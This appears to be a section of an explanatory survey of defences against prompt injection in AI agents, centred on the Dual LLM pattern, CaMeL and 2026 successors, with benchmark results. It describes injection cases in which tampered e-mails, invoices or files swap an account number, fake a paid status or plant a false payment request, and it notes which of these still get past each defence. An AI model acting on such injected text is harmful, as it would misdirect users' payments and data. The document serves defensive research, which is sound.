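Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed that no model should have both untrusted text and tools. A *privileged* model takes the user's request and can call tools. A *quarantined* model reads untrusted text but has no tools. A *controller*, which is ordinary software, passes work between them. If the employee asks for a summary of the latest e-mail, the system works like this:

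1. The privileged model requests the e-mail. The controller fetches it and stores it under the name `$VAR1`.
2. The privileged model requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller gives the e-mail to the quarantined model and stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
3. The privileged model asks the controller to display `$VAR2`, and the employee reads the summary.

The privileged model handles only the names, so an instruction in the e-mail never enters its context. Willison allowed one exception, for answers the controller can check, such as a category from a fixed list.

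He also called his solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that lets untrusted text through can undo the protection. Researchers at Google DeepMind later pointed out that injected text can also make the quarantined model return a false account number when it extracts one from an invoice. The privileged model then sends the payment to that account without reading the number.

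### How CaMeL would pay the invoice

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by the same researchers, proposed a remedy called CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". Its capabilities are labels on data, unlike the references that Hardy proposed for the compiler.

CaMeL turns the user's request into a program. For the €1,200 invoice, a simplified version might be:

```python
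email = read_email("latest message from the supplier")
path = quarantined_model("Where is the invoice?", email)
invoice = read_file(path)
account = quarantined_model("Which account number?", invoice)
entries = list_transactions()
paid = quarantined_model("Already paid, yes or no?", invoice, entries)
if not paid:
    send_payment(to_account=account, amount=1200, currency="EUR")
```

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, and Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain the procedure, which in this case would run as follows:

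1. The privileged model writes the plan from the employee's request and the tool descriptions. It hasn't read any e-mail, so an e-mail can't influence the plan.
2. An *interpreter*, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and calls the tools. It stores their outputs without showing them to the privileged model.
3. When the plan needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model. That model has no tools and can only return a value, such as an account number.
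4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with who may read it. The account number inherits the invoice's label. The amount comes from the employee's request, so it counts as trusted.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a *policy*, a short function that examines the arguments and their labels. The policy allows or refuses the call, and the application can ask the employee about a refused one.

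Here is what an attacker could achieve by changing the e-mail or the invoice:

| The attacker's aim | Result |
|---|---|
| Add a second payment | Fails, because the plan contains only one |
| Run a system command | Fails, because the plan doesn't use `run_command` |
| Raise the amount to €12,000 | Fails, because the amount comes from the employee |
| Make the invoice look paid | Can work, and the supplier then gets no money |
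| Replace the account number | Depends on the policy |

With no policy, the bank would receive a payment order for the attacker's account. A policy that accepts only trusted account numbers would stop that order, but it would also stop every genuine payment based on an invoice. The firm can instead use its existing payment rule as the policy, so that payments to accounts in the supplier register go through and payments to unknown accounts are referred to the employee.

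The privileged model does read the tool descriptions, which CaMeL treats as trusted, so a poisoned description could influence the plan itself. A detector like Song and colleagues' could help, because it checks those descriptions.

CaMeL can also improve privacy. The privileged model never receives the contents of the mailbox, so a firm could have a powerful model from an outside company write the plan and run a smaller quarantined model on its own computers.

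### What CaMeL costs

No attack succeeded in CaMeL's published results with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, which Bhagwatkar and colleagues quote. The agent completed 53.6% of the harmless tasks, compared with 83.0% in their own runs without a defence. CaMeL also used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

The output filter matched CaMeL's attack success rate of zero and completed far more tasks. But that result covers only the attacks in the test, while CaMeL's plan prevents an e-mail from adding a payment however the attacker words it.

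Later tests found larger drops in the number of harmless tasks completed. *SecureClaw* (2026), a paper on a competing defence, reports running CaMeL on the whole benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks (29.9%). The researchers had to adapt CaMeL's code to their test program, which may explain part of the drop.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with and without its policies:

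| Set-up | Model | Harmless tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Without policies | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| Without policies | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| With policies | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| With policies | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |

The policies stopped the last few attacks but reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half. The suite has only 16 banking tasks, and the researchers ran each one three times, so the percentages are rough. They also didn't run the models without CaMeL, and the models might have resisted many of the attacks on their own.

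Two of the five successes came from a task where the user asks the agent to follow a file's instructions exactly. The privileged model wrote a plan with a branch for every tool, and the file's text could determine which branch ran. A fixed plan offers little protection if untrusted text can trigger any action.

CaMeL seems to interfere less with tasks as models improve. Peters-Gill and colleagues also tested it, without policies, on 112 professional tasks. It reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. CaMeL also requires some extra work from developers. The privileged model has to plan how to handle a tool's output without an example of it, so the researchers had to add the exact output format to every tool description.

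Planning is especially expensive for agents that operate a graphical interface, because the plan has to cover whatever might appear on screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that running 17 of these tasks cost $5.40 with CaMeL and $11.57 with an added consistency check. The planning model produced about three times as many tokens as all calls to the quarantined model combined.

### Successors from 2026

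CaMeL was designed for one agent, so it doesn't stop a second agent from treating e-mail text that the first passes on as an instruction from its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues' *multi-CaMeL* therefore gives agents one channel for instructions and another for data, and the interpreter keeps tool outputs out of the instruction channel. In their AgentDojo tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. On the professional tasks, multi-CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by another 3.2 percentage points on average.

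*CaMeLoT* adds a check of the whole plan before any tool runs. It converts the plan into a map of every path the program could take, then uses a *model checker*, a program that tests whether a rule holds on all of them. A rule for payments might be:

AG(send_payment ⇒ ¬(account_untrusted ∨ amount_untrusted))

AG means "at every point on every path", ⇒ means "implies", ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". The rule therefore forbids any payment whose account number or amount comes from an untrusted source. The invoice plan breaks this rule, and the checker returns the path that violates it before the agent has read any e-mail. The privileged model can then repair the plan, for instance by taking the account number from the supplier register.

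This check can also enforce rules about order, such as requiring approval before a payment. It can't determine how many times a loop will run, so it allows for possibilities that can't occur and may reject some safe plans.

Garby and colleagues worked on a different weakness, which is that labels protect only the information they are attached to. When a CaMeL plan fails, for example, the system tries again, and error messages from the failed attempt can influence the new plan without carrying their labels. CaMeL censors these messages to reduce the risk, but it comes with no proof that this is enough.

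The researchers built a programming language in which every value has a label. They used a proof checker to prove a property called *noninterference*, which means that changing the untrusted data can't change the probabilities of what the trusted part of a program does. The proof has two exceptions. Untrusted data may affect whether the program finishes, and a program may explicitly mark a piece of data as trusted, which is called *endorsing* it.

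The RANDORI agent first tests its plan with simulated tools, so errors appear before it reads any real data. Using GPT-5.2 and with its protections on, it completed 75% of the harmless banking tasks. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded.

Both of those attacks targeted the same task, in which the user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false request. The labels correctly recorded that the payment details came from the file, but they couldn't show whether the request was genuine. The original CaMeL's evaluation included the same kind of attack, which its designers placed outside the scope of their defence.

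### What each design pattern gives up

CaMeL is one of several ways to separate untrusted text from an agent's decisions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns that follow one principle. Once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger an action with harmful side effects. Each pattern gives up some of the agent's flexibility:

| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up |
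|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks actions from a fixed list and never reads the results | Anything not on the list, and steps that depend on a result |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads any outside text | Changing the plan later |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Answers that need free text or a comparison of documents |
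| Dual LLM | A privileged model plans and a quarantined model reads | The planner's ability to read what it is working on |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a whole program in advance, as in CaMeL | Tasks that a model can't write out in advance |
| Context-minimisation | The system removes the user's message before the model writes its answer | Details of the message that the answer might need |

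The patterns also protect against different attacks. Under plan-then-execute, an altered invoice can't add a payment but can still change the account number. Context-minimisation mainly protects against injections in the user's own message, which may include text copied from a website.

Map-reduce would suit a firm that wants to collect this month's invoices. One model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can make the model misclassify that file, but it can't affect the other files or make the agent send them elsewhere.

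Developers can choose the pattern that least limits their product's usefulness. A customer-service assistant with five permitted actions loses little under the action-selector pattern, but the same restriction would make a coding agent almost useless, because its next step depends on the error messages it reads.

### When the plan depends on the text

An agent can't plan how to carry out some requests until it has read the data they refer to. If the employee says "do the tasks in my manager's e-mail", a model that hasn't read the e-mail can't determine which tools it needs. CaMeL can prepare branches for outcomes that the model predicts, but not for an arbitrary list of tasks.

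*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways around this. In FIDES, an earlier system, the planning model may read untrusted text, but the system then marks the model's whole context as untrusted and restricts what the model can do. The paper's own agent, PRUDENTIA, builds on FIDES and can also ask the user to endorse the text first. If the e-mail lists ten tasks that each need a trusted context, one endorsement replaces ten approvals.

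This reply works if the user can judge the text. A user can easily check a manager's short list but could easily miss one altered line in a long document. Many requests also don't need it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think an e-mail and calendar assistant can usually choose its actions and their order from the user's request alone.

### The work of writing policies

Someone has to decide which sources to trust and what each tool may do with their data, and keep those decisions up to date. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, finds such rules hard to think through and is nervous about asking ordinary users to do so.

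Kolluri and colleagues reply that two general policies are enough to secure most tool calls:

- *Trusted action* permits a call only if the decision to make it, and any arguments that matter, come from trusted sources.
- *Permitted flow* lets a tool send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

General policies are much easier to maintain than a separate rule for every situation. But the trusted-action policy would refuse the invoice payment whether the account number was genuine or false, so the employee would have to approve every payment. The firm can avoid that only by writing a more specific rule that uses its supplier register.

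CaMeLoT can use a language model to draft formal rules from plain language, which saves some work. A person still has to check that the draft matches what the firm intended, because the model checker will enforce a mistaken rule as strictly as a correct one.

### When everything becomes untrusted

Labels spread for the same reason that budgets shrink in ChainCaps: a system can't tell exactly which inputs a model used. If a value *z* comes from *x* and *y*, it gets the combined label:

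ℓ(*z*) = ℓ(*x*) ⊔ ℓ(*y*)

When ⊔ combines trust labels, one untrusted input makes the result untrusted. In an ordinary agent, a single e-mail therefore makes every later decision untrusted. Even CaMeL's plan for the invoice has this problem, because it pays only if the bank's records show no earlier payment, and outsiders write some of the text in those records. A system that also tracks the conditions an action depends on would label the payment untrusted, even though the check for duplicates makes it safer.

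Keeping untrusted text out of the planning model's context slows this spread, and endorsement can reverse it. In Garby and colleagues' tests, removing endorsement reduced the share of completed banking tasks from 75% to 62.5% with one model and from 64.6% to 54.2% with another. However, both of RANDORI's failures happened with endorsement on, and the same attack did not succeed with it off.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that a fair comparison should count how often each system asks a person for approval. Tests usually let an undefended agent act without asking, but real products ask before many consequential actions. On AgentDojo, adding basic labels to an ordinary agent cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the share of tasks completed. PRUDENTIA needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than existing systems, and it completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES when neither could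 ask a person.

For payments, endorsement is still risky, because an employee who endorses the whole invoice also endorses the account number printed on it.
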